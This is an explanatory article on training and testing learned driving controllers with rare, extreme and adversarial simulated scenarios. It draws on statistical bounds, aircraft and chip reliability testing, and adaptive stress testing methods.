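# Training and testing learned controllers on rare and adversarial simulated scenarios

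## Why rare situations are simulated, and what the simulations are used for

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a function that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and engineers train it instead of writing out its rules. The controller of a driverless car receives camera images, laser range measurements and the car's speed, and returns steering and braking commands several times a second. A walking robot's controller receives joint angles and returns motor torques. Such controllers tend to do well in situations that resemble their training data, but the situations in which a failure is most serious seldom occur, so the data contain few or no examples of them. Engineers produce the missing examples with a simulator, a program that repeatedly computes what the controller would observe, takes the action it returns, and works out how the surroundings change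 over the next fraction of a second.

When a car approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb, the pedestrian nearly always stays there, and the car should drive past at a sensible speed with some room to the side. Very rarely, the pedestrian steps out. A simulated episode of this encounter is a scenario, defined by the starting state (the car at 50 km/h, the pedestrian 40 metres ahead), the surroundings (a wet road, a parked van) and the behaviour of everything other than the controller (the pedestrian steps off after 1.2 seconds).

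In a replay, the car moves as the policy steers it, but the pedestrian repeats recorded movements. Suppose that in the recording the car kept its speed and the pedestrian waited. If the policy slows the car to a crawl in the replay, the pedestrian still waits, though a real one might well take the slowing car as an invitation to cross. In a closed-loop simulation, the controller's actions change what happens next, so the pedestrian can respond. However, somebody has to model that response, and Liu and Feng (2024) warn in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that inaccurate models of road users can make a vehicle look safer or more dangerous than it is.

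A fair test scenario should also fall within the controller's operating domain and be solvable. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the controller to work, such as city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. A collision on an icy mountain road doesn't count against a policy that must never drive there, though it may count against whatever allowed it to. A scenario is solvable if at least one feasible policy could get through it safely. A car at 50 km/h that starts braking after 0.3 seconds, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 18 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, no policy can avoid the collision from that starting state. If the same scenario starts a few seconds earlier, a policy that has slowed to 30 km/h by the time the pedestrian steps out needs only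 about 7.5 metres to stop.

### Why road miles do not settle the matter

The obvious alternative to all this is to drive real cars and count failures. A short piece of statistics shows how far that goes. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial, and suppose that n independent trials have all gone well. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

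p ≈ 3/n.

If a policy passes 300 pedestrians without hitting one, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its collision rate per pass. After 3,000 passes without a collision, the bound falls to about 0.1%. The 95% means that a policy with a collision rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of producing a record with no collisions. It does not mean that the collision rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

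The rule is well established in drug safety, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out that any count of zero raises the question of how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. The question also arises in road tests, where a trained operator usually takes over when a failure looms, and the developer must work out afterwards whether a crash would otherwise have followed.

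Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, applies the same reasoning, treating each mile as one trial. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

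That is the easiest version of the question, and it is a harsh test even so. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would expect three deaths in 275 million miles and would come through without any only 5% of the time. A fleet twice as safe would still fail about three times in four. Anyone who wants to measure the rate, or to show an improvement over human drivers, has to let some deaths happen and count them, and then the distances grow much longer. Kalra and Paddock's figures, with the driving time for the same hundred cars, are these:

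| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures on the way | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

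The 80% power in the last row is the chance that the test detects the improvement if it is real. If the improvement is 5% instead of 20%, the distance required for deaths rises to 215 billion miles.

A decade later, the fatality rate is almost the same. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, puts it at 1.10, after a rise to 1.38 in 2021. But mileage without a human driver has grown. The robotaxi operator Waymo reports 271.3 million such miles through June 2026, just short of the 275 million.

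Waymo's mileage does not yet meet that test. The 275 million figure applies to a record free of deaths, but Waymo's published comparison includes deaths in a broader category, "serious injury or worse". The French technology site Clubic notes in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the company still has too few miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the national death rate is the wrong comparison for its operating domain. The fleet's software also changes over the years. A retrained policy is a new function, so miles driven by its predecessor are evidence of its safety only if nothing that matters got worse.

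Road driving can provide enough data to measure more common outcomes. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same areas, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. This fits Kalra and Paddock's table, because detecting large differences in frequent events takes comparatively few miles. But developers get this evidence only after the cars are on the road, and they need some grounds for confidence before then.

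Rarity makes learning harder, as well as measurement. At each step of training, a program takes a batch of samples, computes a gradient for each (how a small change in the network's parameters would affect the objective), and averages the gradients. Liu and Feng consider the case in which only the dangerous samples carry useful information. If these make up a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the data and the ordinary samples contribute nothing on average, including the ordinary samples gives the same average in expectation but multiplies its variance by at least 10ʳ. This also assumes, roughly, that dangerous samples do not have systematically larger or smaller gradients. With one dangerous sample in a million, the program would need at least a million times as many samples for the same precision. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. In perception, they say, common cases often outnumber safety-critical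 ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods of rebalancing data handle ratios below a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous samples to learn from.

Simulation reduces the number of test miles needed only when engineers choose which scenarios to run. If they sample simulated pedestrians at the frequencies found on real streets, they still need the same 275 million miles, though these are cheaper and nobody gets hurt.

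### Rare, extreme and adversarial scenarios

Stress scenarios are rarer, harsher or more hostile than those expected in use. It helps to distinguish these three qualities, which people often conflate.

A rare scenario has a low probability in the operating domain and need not be dangerous. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb might be carrying a large mirror, so that the car's cameras record what looks like a second street. Nothing moves fast and nobody steps into the road, but the training data may contain no such image.

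In an extreme scenario, some measurable quantity is near the end of its range. For example, a pedestrian steps out in the ordinary way, but rain has reduced the tyres' grip to the lowest value the operating domain allows, so the stopping distance is longer. Engineers can construct such scenarios without knowing anything about the policy, by setting the quantity near its limit.

An adversarial scenario comes from a search for conditions that make a particular controller fail. The adversary, which may be a search procedure or another learned agent, might vary when a pedestrian steps off the kerb and where a van is positioned until the controller fails. The walking speed, road surface and size of the van may all be ordinary, and a different controller might handle the same combination easily. *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, an article by Bates for the US National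 Science Foundation, describes a version with cars. Researchers at the University of Michigan trained simulated background vehicles to learn when to make a dangerous manoeuvre near the vehicle under test. They claim that the method could cut the necessary test miles by 99.99%, which would reduce 275 million miles to 27,500. Their work dealt mainly with moving objects and road geometry, leaving weather and other conditions for later.

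A scenario can be rare, extreme and adversarial at once, but each quality serves a different purpose in testing. Rare scenarios test for gaps in the training data, extreme ones test physical margins, and adversarial ones test for failures the engineers did not anticipate.

### Finding, estimating and retraining

Engineers put stress scenarios to three uses, and a set of scenarios that suits one of them can be useless or misleading for another.

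When the aim is to find failures, how often a scenario occurs in reality hardly matters. If the policy hits a pedestrian in even one solvable scenario inside the operating domain, that proves the fault exists, and engineers can start looking for its cause. The best scenarios for this purpose concentrate on suspected weak points, and an adversary is a natural tool for producing them. However, the number of failures found depends as much on the effort and skill of the search as on the quality of the policy.

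Estimating how often the policy would fail in use is a different task, because it requires a known probability for every scenario. Suppose that one real pedestrian in 10,000 steps out, and that the policy hits 4% of those who do. The collision rate in use is then 4 in a million passes. If engineers build a test in which every second pedestrian steps out, they will see a collision in 2% of passes. To recover the rate in use, which is the one relevant to whether the car may go on the road, they must multiply each test result by an importance weight, the scenario's probability in use divided by its probability in the test. That weight cannot be computed for an adversary that reports only its successes, so the failures it collects, however alarming, cannot be used to estimate the rate.

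Finally, retraining needs scenarios from which the policy can learn general behaviour. An unsolvable scenario has no safe behaviour to learn. If a single failure is repeated a thousand times, the policy may learn only a narrow rule, such as braking beside white vans. The training set therefore needs to vary the vans, timings and pedestrians around each failure, and to include cases where the pedestrian stays put. Scenario frequencies need not match those on real streets, but they affect what the policy learns.

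Once a scenario has been used for training, it no longer counts as independent evidence of a policy's performance. Suppose engineers collect 300 scenarios in which the policy failed, train until it passes all 300, and then use the rule of three to claim a failure rate below 3/300, or 1%, on scenarios of that kind. The rule assumes that a policy with failure probability p passes n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. That assumption fails here because the engineers kept training until the policy passed every scenario. A policy that had merely memorised the 300 cases would pass them all, whatever its p on new ones. Engineers can still use the old scenarios for the limited purpose of checking whether a later version has lost an ability. To support a claim about new situations, they need held-out scenarios, which they use only for testing.

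Unlike searching for failures or estimating their rate, retraining changes the policy, and a controller trained mostly on hazards may behave badly in ordinary situations. Liu and Feng's theorem assumes that ordinary samples contribute nothing on average to what the network should learn. They defend this assumption for training adversarial background vehicles, which have little to learn from quiet traffic. It looks wrong for a driving policy, because the thousands of pedestrians who stay on the kerb are the data from which the policy should learn to keep driving. If most of them are removed, the policy may come to brake needlessly for everyone who stands near a road, which would hold up traffic and invite collisions from behind. A test made up only of hazards will not expose this conservative behaviour, because braking for the pedestrian is correct in those scenarios.

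## What load, endurance and proof tests in engineering can teach

Makers of wings, engines and microchips have long faced the same shortage of failures. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, calls this a paradox: the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failure data that would prove it. Estimates of a failure rate are more precise when they are based on more failures, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. Manufacturers therefore provoke failures by loading products more heavily, or running them longer or hotter, than customers will, and must then work out what those failures imply about ordinary use.

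### Static load tests

US rules for airliners are based on the limit load, the highest load that designers expect in service. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires the structure to carry this load without harmful permanent deformation. Designers multiply the limit load by a safety factor, normally 1.5, to get the ultimate load, which the structure must carry for at least three seconds without failing.

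On 28 March 2010, Boeing loaded a 787 airframe to 150% of the most extreme forces expected in service. The wings bent upwards by about 7.6 metres, and engineers raised the cabin pressure to 150% of its normal maximum. Ten days later, after going through thousands of measurements, Boeing (2010) announced that the airframe had met every requirement.

The Airbus A380's wing carried its limit load but broke just short of the ultimate load. Flight International reported that in one trial engineers held the limit load for about 45 minutes while they checked that the spoilers and ailerons still worked. In the ultimate-load test in February 2006, the wing broke between the engines at 1.45 times the limit load, 3.3% below the target, according to Associated Press' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) adds that Airbus's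 computer model had predicted the breaking point to within 3%, and that earlier efforts to save weight may have left no room for error.

The A380 test, in which the wing broke, was arguably the more informative of the two. It gave Airbus the wing's actual breaking strength, the location of its weakest point, and a check on the model. A pass at 1.5 times the limit load shows only that one airframe, under one pattern of loads, is at least that strong.

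The counterpart for a controller is a scenario with harsher conditions, but engineers can't simply copy the factor of 1.5, because training can't give a car more grip in the way that a manufacturer can make a wing stronger. Suppose the operating domain includes wet roads on which a car can brake at 4 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car needs about 28 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, a good policy stops with 2 metres to spare. Dividing the grip by 1.5 raises the stopping distance to about 40 metres, which makes the scenario unsolvable if there is no room to swerve.

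Engineers learn more by keeping the grip at the limit of the domain and moving the pedestrian closer with each run. If the policy first fails at 34 metres, when 28 would have been enough, they have found a fault and know its size.

### Endurance and fatigue tests

A structure that survives one heavy load may still break after thousands of lighter ones, because repeated loading can start small cracks and lengthen them. Between 2010 and 2015, Boeing put a complete 787 airframe and a separate forward fuselage section through as many as 165,000 simulated flights. Boeing's *787 Quality Information* says this is 3.75 times the design service objective, which implies an objective of 44,000 flights, and reports no fatigue in the composite airframe. An average 787 makes about 600 flights a year, so the test covered about 275 years of service. Boeing published this summary to rebut claims about the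 aircraft's structural integrity, which is a reason for some caution, though regulators require such testing for certification. The large multiple is useful because two test articles have to represent more than a thousand aircraft, no two of them exactly alike.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Calibration tests* (2010) and the accompanying endurance rule require jet engines to run for at least 150 hours, usually as a six-hour sequence repeated 25 times. Manufacturers must then recheck the engine's power for any change, take the whole engine apart, and check that adjustable components have kept their settings within limits recorded at the start. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets out this teardown requirement for piston engines, and it applies to jet engines too. These tests qualify a design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Tests* rule for aircraft engines, manufacturers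 must also run the engines they build from that design, including at least five hours at rated maximum continuous power.

Very long simulated runs don't wear a controller the way repeated flights wear an aircraft's metal, because driving leaves a neural network's parameters unchanged unless the network keeps learning in service. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, a policy that passes a scenario once will pass an exact repeat of it 165,000 times.

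Long runs are still worthwhile if the situations vary, because the controller meets more of them. The rule of three limits what a record without failures proves. Long runs also give errors time to build up outside the controller's parameters. The car's estimate of its own position may drift, its list of nearby objects may fill with things that are no longer there, and a network with memory may carry something over from an hour ago. Separate 20-second scenarios, each starting fresh, would miss these errors.

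The distinction between testing a design and testing each engine also needs adjusting for learned policies. Copies of a policy are identical, so developers don't need to repeat the scenario tests for every car. But a retrained policy is more like a new engine design than another engine of the same design, so a short acceptance run is not enough.

### Soak tests, load tests and injected faults

Software engineers also run endurance tests, even though software does not wear out. In a soak test, they run a program under a realistic load for days or weeks and watch for slow changes, such as memory that the program allocates and never releases.

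The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), ordered airlines to switch off the Boeing 787's electrical power at intervals, because an aircraft powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating current. A software counter in the generator control units would overflow and put them into a failsafe mode. IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Aircraft Power* quotes the regulator's warning that all four units would do this at the same time, whatever the phase of flight. Having four units gave no protection because they shared the fault. The 248 days fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which would overflow after 2³¹ counts, or 248.6 days. According to HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*, laboratory testing revealed the problem. Regular power-downs remained the remedy until the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives;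 The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software.

Engineers who suspect such a counter can set it just below its maximum and watch the system for a few minutes instead of waiting 248 days. They can test a driving policy the same way by saving the position error, object list and network memory from the end of a long simulated drive, loading them at the start of a short scenario, and then having the pedestrian step out.

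A load test increases the number of simultaneous demands until the software slows down or fails. For a website, the demands are page requests. For a driverless car, they might be a dozen pedestrians at a junction, two cyclists and an approaching ambulance, none of them difficult to handle alone. If the computing time grows with the number of objects, the car's commands arrive late, and at 50 km/h the car travels 2.8 metres during an extra 0.2 seconds of delay. A simulator that stops its clock while the controller computes will hide this failure, so the simulated traffic has to keep moving during the test.

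Engineers can also keep the demands the same and break part of the system while it is running, a practice known as fault injection. Netflix made it famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down the company's own servers to test whether the streaming service can cope without them. In a simulated car, engineers might cut off one camera halfway through an episode, delay the brake command, or make the laser scanner repeat its last reading. The repeated reading may be the most dangerous, because the data still look valid even if a pedestrian has moved. Netflix can test a live service this way because losing a server should barely affect viewers. A fault in a driverless car could injure someone, so its developer has good reason to start in simulation or on a closed track.

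### Accelerated life tests

Unlike the other tests, accelerated life tests provide a way to convert a short, severe test into the equivalent of a long period of ordinary use.

One way to shorten an endurance test is to use the product more often. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, 14 times the normal rate, the median life falls to about 10 months. The conversion assumes that the bearing survives the same number of loads however quickly they follow one another. A toaster with no time to cool between cycles would break this assumption, because the built-up heat may itself damage it.

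For a controller, the equivalent is to make hazards more frequent. If one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out on real streets and one in 10 does so in the simulator, the policy faces 1,000 times as many hazards for the same number of pedestrians. The results carry over to real streets if the policy handles each hazard as it would after miles of quiet driving. A policy with a memory may not, because after three pedestrians have stepped out within a minute, it may be more cautious with the fourth. The test would then understate how often the policy fails when a hazard comes as a surprise. Starting each encounter with a memory saved from a quiet drive would remove most of this problem.

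Chip makers speed up ageing with heat instead. Many of the processes that destroy a chip are chemical reactions or movements of atoms, and their rate rises with temperature according to the Arrhenius equation:

R = A exp(−Eₐ/kT)

Here T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and A is a constant of the process. Eₐ, the activation energy, is roughly the energy barrier that the reaction has to cross. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate at the temperature of use removes A and gives the acceleration factor:

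AF = exp[(Eₐ/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

For an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts (eV), a test at 125 °C (398.15 K) and use at 55 °C (328.15 K), Eₐ/k is about 8,123 K, and the difference between the reciprocals of the two temperatures is 5.358 × 10⁻⁴ per kelvin. Their product is 4.352, and exp(4.352) is about 78, so a 1,000-hour test is equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or almost nine years.

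This is routine practice. *Details of Reliability Calculations*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the acceleration factor as 77 and equates the 1,000 hours with ten years of use, though 77,000 hours is closer to nine. According to Texas Instruments' *Semiconductor Quality and Reliability*, the default set by JEDEC, the industry's standards body, is 1,000 hours at 125 °C, but most modern chips undergo 300 hours at 150 °C instead. With Analog Devices' factor of 258 for that temperature, the shorter test also represents about 77,000 hours of use.

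To estimate the failure rate, engineers multiply the test hours by the acceleration factor. If 100 chips complete the 1,000 hours at 125 °C without a failure, the test counts as 7.8 million hours of use. Assuming a constant failure rate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 divided by 7.8 million, or about 0.4 failures per million hours. A similar factor for driving would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to about 3.5 million.

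This step assumes that the same failure mechanism operates at both temperatures and that a known law links the rate of that mechanism to temperature. The standards body ASTM calls the first assumption crucial to the validity of the final estimate. NIST adds that each kind of failure generally has its own acceleration factor. The same 1,000 hours are equivalent to only 2.6 years for a failure with an activation energy of 0.5 eV, but to 57 years for one with 1.0 eV, so a chip that can fail in both ways has no single equivalent age.

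Escobar and Meeker describe a test in which engineers aged light-emitting diodes at several temperatures and two levels of current to predict their life at 20 °C and 20 milliamps. At the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps, a new failure mechanism appeared. The engineers at first included those data and got physically impossible lifetimes, so they left them out of the final analysis.

Not everyone would accept even an acceleration factor of 78. Escobar and Meeker quote the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who thought factors of 10 reasonable but dismissed much larger ones as "figments of the imagination". NIST is more favourable, noting that the Arrhenius model has worked well for failures that depend on chemical reactions, diffusion or migration. When chip makers disagree about an activation energy, they can at least run experiments to measure it.

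### Where the analogy fails

Heating a chip speeds up a process that would eventually destroy it at 55 °C as well, and the activation energy of that process lets engineers convert test hours into service hours. Fog gives a driving policy different images, to which it may respond differently, rather than bringing forward a collision that would have happened later in clear weather. A driving policy has no activation energy, and no known law converts foggy miles into an equivalent number of clear ones, or any other measure of simulated severity into service life.

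Engineers can use importance weights without a theory of ageing, but calculating the weights requires scenario probabilities, which a simulator's severity setting does not provide.

Escobar and Meeker distinguish quantitative accelerated tests, which predict a product's life in use, from qualitative ones, which expose weaknesses in its design. In a qualitative test, engineers might shake a product and change its temperature rapidly until something fails, then find the cause and correct it. Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky to predict ordinary performance from the results. Using an adversary to search for a controller's failures is a qualitative test.

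The static load test also has a weakness as a model for testing learned controllers, because a controller that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one, even on a single scale of difficulty. A beam that holds 1.5 times its load, by contrast, will normally hold the load itself, because the lower load puts less stress on the same material in the same places. Even for aircraft, this is true only within one pattern of loading, which is why the regulations require proof of strength for each critical loading condition.

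Suppose a policy has learned to slow to 30 km/h in heavy rain but keeps to 50 km/h in dry weather. A pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. In the rain, the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops in about 11 metres. On the dry road, it brakes at 7 metres per second squared but needs 18 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. The policy passes the scenario with poorer grip but fails the one with better grip because it adjusts its behaviour to the conditions, which a beam cannot do. Engineers therefore have to test ordinary and intermediate conditions as well as extreme ones.

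Excessive stress can also produce failures that would never occur in service. Escobar and Meeker cite a case in which a manufacturer spent heavily to remove such a failure. A simulator can easily produce them, for example by having a pedestrian accelerate faster than any human can, or by starting the episode after a collision has become unavoidable. Retraining the policy on such cases wastes effort, and may also teach it a useless precaution that it then applies to pedestrians who behave normally.

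### When the test changes the thing tested

Proof tests are the closest parallel to training that distorts a controller. In a proof test, engineers load a part beyond its working level to show that it is sound. The overload can weaken the part, for example by starting an unnoticed crack. In the best-known aviation case, the overload strengthened the part instead, and the consequences were worse than a broken part.

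The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner with a pressurised cabin, entered service in 1952. British rules required a proof test at 1.33 times the working pressure. FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study of the aircraft's accidents, recounts that the company went further, loading a prototype fuselage about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure and another 2,000 times to slightly above working pressure. In 1953, when new fatigue requirements began to appear, de Havilland used the same fuselage for a fatigue test. It lasted 16,000 cycles, well over the planned life of 10,000.

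In 1954, one Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights and another near Naples after 900, killing 56 people in all. Investigators then tested a Comet from the fleet in a water tank, where its cabin failed after a total of about 3,060 real and simulated flights. They attributed the Elba accident to metal fatigue and thought the same explanation probably applied to Naples, where they had recovered little wreckage. The squarish windows concentrated stress at their corners. In the prototype, the high proof pressure had permanently altered the metal at those corners, a process called cold-working, which made it more resistant to fatigue. The aircraft in service had never had this treatment, so the prototype's result of 16,000 cycles, though correct for that fuselage, did not apply to them.

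The British rules changed in 1956 to require a fatigue test on a complete pressure cabin that had not been used in earlier strength tests. The proof test had strengthened the fuselage it was applied to, but not the rest of the fleet. Training may likewise improve a policy on its practice scenarios without improving it on others, and testing on held-out scenarios helps protect against mistaking that for a general improvement.

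Pressurising a fuselage changes the metal, but running a fixed policy through a simulator does not change its parameters, so engineers can test the same policy as often as they like. Training on the results does change the parameters, and it can also make the policy worse in ordinary traffic.

### Practices worth keeping

An aircraft engineer could reasonably reply that much of this criticism targets a claim nobody makes about wings. The factor of 1.5 is a margin for loads, materials and workmanship that may turn out worse than expected. It does not convert three seconds under load into years of service, and Boeing tested fatigue separately. So it seems that controller developers can adopt the habits of structural testing without an equivalent of the Arrhenius equation, provided they don't quote the results as failure rates.

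Measuring margins is also easy in simulation. None of the diodes in Escobar and Meeker's example had failed by the end of the test, but engineers could see how far each one had dimmed. In a simulator, developers can record the smallest gap between car and pedestrian instead of just whether they collided. This would distinguish two policies that both pass 300 scenarios, one stopping 3 metres short and the other 30 centimetres short.

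Developers can also test to failure, as Airbus in effect did. They make the scenario harder than the requirement, while keeping it solvable, until the policy fails. If they write down beforehand where they expect it to fail, the result also tests their understanding. Suppose the policy is required to cope with a pedestrian 45 metres away, and the developers expect it to cope down to 29 metres. If it fails at 40, it has met the requirement but still deserves investigation.

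The power check after an engine's endurance run closely resembles a regression run, in which developers repeat a fixed set of scenarios after every change to the policy. Developers could borrow two practices from the engine rules. Engineers must determine any change in power, even if the engine still looks healthy, and they record the permitted limits for its settings before the test begins. For a controller, developers would measure the rate of needless braking before retraining, decide how large an increase is acceptable, and then repeat the ordinary scenarios as well as the hard ones after retraining.

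## Building a set of hard scenarios and searching it for failures

A simulated street scene has far more to adjust than a wing test, in which engineers raise one load until something breaks. Suppose a simulator needs six numbers for a pedestrian at each step: two components of acceleration, and four errors in the car's measurements of her position and speed. An episode of 50 steps then has 300 numbers. Even if each could take only two values, a single crossing would have about 10⁹⁰ versions.

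Engineers can't run every possible scenario, and random sampling rarely finds a failure, so they narrow the possibilities before searching. They define what counts as a failure, then choose what may vary and by how much. Next they generate scenarios, search them for failures, and sort the failures by cause.

### Failure, variation and plausibility

A program must check for failure at every step, so the definition of failure has to be exact. Researchers who test aircraft collision-avoidance systems use the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For a car, "any contact with a pedestrian" is just as easy to check, but a search using that definition can also count a pedestrian running into the side of a stationary car as a failure.

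Engineers then choose what the search may change, such as starting positions, the behaviour of other road users, or sensor errors. The search cannot find failures that depend on changing anything they hold fixed. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) examined an aircraft system with noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed its instructions after a few seconds' delay. The search could not have found a failure that depends on a radar error or on a pilot ignoring an instruction.

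Plausibility limits exclude impossible events from the search. In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues alter the paths of vehicles in recorded traffic. They compute each new path with a bicycle model, which treats the vehicle as having one front and one rear wheel, so it can turn only along curves and never slides sideways. They also limit its acceleration and the rate at which its path may bend. They reject any path that would hit another road user, or the car that made the recording if that car kept to its original course. This rule also helps keep the scenario solvable, because the human driver's recorded path remains free of collisions.

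Such limits exclude impossible deviations but don't distinguish likely ones from unlikely ones. A probability model assigns each deviation a likelihood. For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues used an existing statistical model learned from radar data covering all US airspace. Models of pedestrians are often much cruder. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course whatever the car does, but acknowledged that real pedestrians respond to the car and vary in how attentive they are. A search that uses this model can find failures that are likely under that assumption but may not be likely on a real street.

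### Where the scenarios come from

Experts can write scenarios by hand and then vary the positions and speeds in them. According to Wang and colleagues, this is standard practice in industry, and the scripts usually involve only one or two road users who matter. Scripts are good for covering well-known hazards but poor for discovering others, because an expert has to think of a hazard before writing it down.

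Recorded traffic includes details that experts wouldn't bother to invent. Wang and colleagues started with 5,000 25-second drives from several North American cities and selected six-second stretches in which other vehicles were close to the car's possible paths. When they moved a vehicle, they also recomputed the car's laser scanner readings, because the vehicle now blocked a different part of the view. In one scene, the car hits a crossing pedestrian after the search changes the movement of a nearby bus. A test that gives the controller everyone's true position would miss failures that depend on a vehicle or pedestrian being hidden from the car.

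However, ordinary recordings contain almost no crashes. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used about 1,000 surveillance videos of real accidents. Existing software detected the road users, tracked them and estimated their distance from the camera, which gave approximate trajectories. Removing poor footage, clips that started too late and unavoidable collisions left about 144 scenarios involving 385 people or vehicles. Many of these were trying to prevent the crash. The labels include two behaviors that are missing from an adversary that simply drives at the car: braking that reduced the danger (142 cases) and making matters worse by not reacting (83 cases).

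A generative world model is a neural network trained on recordings to generate what sensors would register next. It can create scenes that no test car has recorded, but a scene may look convincing even if its physics or the behaviour of its road users is wrong. Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026 without benchmark results, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well its scenes match real streets.

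Recorded traffic seems the best default of the four because the starting point is real and engineers know exactly what they have changed. They still have to search for changes that make the traffic dangerous.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Lee and colleagues set the problem up as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. At each step an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here the agent is the adversary, and the controller under test is part of its surroundings. The adversary's action at time t is a set of disturbances xₜ, such as a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. If sₜ is the state of the simulation, p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of those disturbances in that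 state, and E is the set of failure states, the problem is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T being in E.

The adversary doesn't need to know how the controller or the simulator works. As Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, the simulator has to offer only three functions:

- *Initialize* puts the simulation in its starting state.
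- *Step* applies the adversary's disturbances, lets the controller respond, and returns the probability of the disturbances and whether a failure has occurred.
- *IsTerminal* reports whether the episode has ended, through a failure or because time has run out.

The reward turns the constrained problem into one that standard reinforcement learning can handle. At every step before the end, the adversary receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is close to zero for ordinary behaviour and strongly negative for strange behaviour. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the total ranks episodes by likelihood. An episode that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus, which may be zero. An episode that runs out of time without a failure incurs a penalty large enough that it scores worse than even a very unlikely failure.

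The penalty usually grows with the miss distance, such as the gap between car and pedestrian. In the pedestrian study by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, it is 10,000 plus 1,000 for each metre. Without the distance term, a miss of 10 centimetres would receive the same penalty as a miss of 10 metres, and the search would have little to guide it until it found a collision by chance.

Suppose that a simulated car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. In the first, she steps off the kerb slightly early, walks slightly faster than usual, and the car's sensor places her slightly too far back. Each deviation has a probability of 0.05, so if they are independent, all three occur with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125. In the second, an oncoming car swerves wildly and forces the car into her path, with probability 0.000001. The three mild deviations are therefore 125 times as likely as the swerve. Their log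 probabilities add up to −9.0, compared with −13.8 for the swerve, so adaptive stress testing returns the mild deviations. An adversary rewarded only for collisions could return either failure, and one also rewarded for violent manoeuvres may well return the swerve.

The result depends on using real log probabilities, and the driving studies often don't. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues replace log p with −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance. For a single variable, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If deviations follow a normal distribution, a mild deviation with a probability of 0.05 lies about 2 standard deviations out, and a swerve with a probability of 0.000001 lies about 4.9 out. The total penalty is then 3.3 for the three mild deviations and 1.8 for the swerve, so the search would return the swerve. Some later versions use M itself as the penalty, which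 gives 5.9 for the mild deviations and 4.9 for the swerve, so the search would still return the swerve. The correct penalty for a normal distribution is half the square of M, which gives 5.8 and 12 and puts the mild deviations first again. Searches that use the simpler penalties still favour gentle disturbances over violent ones of the same duration, but they are not guaranteed to find the most likely failure.

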